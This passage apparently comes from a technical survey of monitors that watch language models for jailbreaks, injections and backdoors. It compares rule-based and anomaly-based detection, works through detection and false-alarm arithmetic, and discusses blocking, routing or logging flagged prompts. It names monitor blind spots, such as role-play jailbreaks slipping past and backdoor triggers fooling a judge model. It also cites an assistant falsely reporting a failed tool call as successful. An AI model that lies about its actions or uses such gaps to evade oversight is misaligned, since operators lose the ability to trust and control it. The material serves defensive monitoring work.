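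*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets operators write explicit rules. The researchers argue that detectors trained on broad collections of misuse raise too many false alarms and cannot explain them. GAVEL looks for smaller elements in a model's hidden states and raises an alarm when they occur in a combination that a rule forbids. For example, an operator could forbid a bank's assistant to ask for a password while claiming to be a member of staff. Security teams already share similar rules for recognising known attacks on computer networks.

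A rule-based monitor such as GAVEL flags only what its rules forbid, so it ignores other inputs, however strange. An anomaly monitor such as LCF flags anything that differs from what is normal, even if it is harmless. The operator knows why a GAVEL rule raised an alarm, but learns from an LCF alarm only that the prompt was unusual.

### Adding an anomaly score to a trained classifier

An operator can also use both approaches at once. Feng and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on the seven kinds of failure missing from their classifiers' training data. These failures also include extreme flattery and attempts to control the user.

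One example shows why an anomaly score might help. In the training data, every call to an outside program succeeded, and the conversations were labelled safe. In the test, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. A classifier that has learned to associate such calls with safe conversations labels this one safe too. An anomaly detector flags it because the training data contained no failed calls, though it doesn't detect that the assistant lied.

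Feng and colleagues tried four anomaly scores. The first three were disagreement among several models, the text's perplexity, and the Mahalanobis distance between hidden states. For the fourth, they trained a model with instructions to recognise unfamiliar conversations. Adding the perplexity and Mahalanobis scores to the classifier raised the average detection rate from 39% to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a classifier with 20 times as many parameters.

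The anomaly scores helped, but the combination still missed more than half of the failures. The gain was also measured with the false-alarm rate fixed only on familiar conversations. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that harmless but unfamiliar conversations can set off an anomaly detector, and suggest adding such conversations to the training data. Six extra points of detection are more likely to be worth the additional false alarms for an operator whose traffic changes little than for one with varied traffic.

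### Blocking, routing or logging

The effect of combining two monitors depends on whether the operator blocks a prompt when either monitor flags it or only when both do. Suppose the monitors have detection rates $d_1$ and $d_2$ and their errors are independent. The combined detection rate is $d_1 d_2$ if both must flag the prompt and $1-(1-d_1)(1-d_2)$ if one flag is enough. The same formulas apply to false-alarm rates.

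The table combines LCF's results on Llama-3 with an invented classifier that catches 90% of jailbreaks and flags 1% of harmless prompts:

| Prompts blocked | DAN | Role-play | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCF alone | 92% | 62% | 13% |
| Invented classifier alone | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Both must flag the prompt | 83% | 56% | 0.13% |
| Either can flag the prompt | 99% | 96% | 14% |

In practice, a prompt that confuses one monitor will often confuse the other, so both the drop in false alarms and the rise in detection would be smaller than if the errors were independent.

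At its published threshold, LCF is a poor choice for blocking prompts on its own. Even when Min and colleagues calibrated it on emails and tested it on other emails, it blocked about one clean email in seven. An operator could block only prompts with extreme scores, such as the email with an order to reply in cipher, whose scores were several times the threshold. This would spare most users but also let less blatant attacks through.

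Sending flagged prompts to a second check is more promising. LCF flags 12% to 22% of clean prompts, not far above the 10% of traffic that Anthropic's early two-stage system sent to its second stage. But an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold to catch the vast majority of known attacks from internal tests. An operator without examples of attacks cannot do this, and would not know that LCF was letting through 38% of role-play prompts.

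The second check must also be able to recognise the attack. A language model that judges prompts can recognise many jailbreaks and injections, but it would classify a backdoor trigger such as "Current year: 2024" as harmless and overrule a correct alarm. For backdoors, the second check has to examine the monitored model's answer, compare it with a trusted model's answer, or use a slow method such as functional attribution.

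An anomaly monitor is best used to log prompts for later review. False alarms then take up staff time but do not disturb users, and the operator can choose how many prompts to review, for example only the 200 highest-scoring ones each day. Reviewers can label any new attack they find and train a probe to detect it, and they can add unfamiliar kinds of harmless prompts to the clean sample.

The drawback is that the first attacks succeed before anyone reads the log. This matters most for an AI agent that can send emails or make payments, because nobody can reliably undo those actions. Its operator could log most alarms but hold any irreversible action that follows an alarm until a second check or a person approves it.
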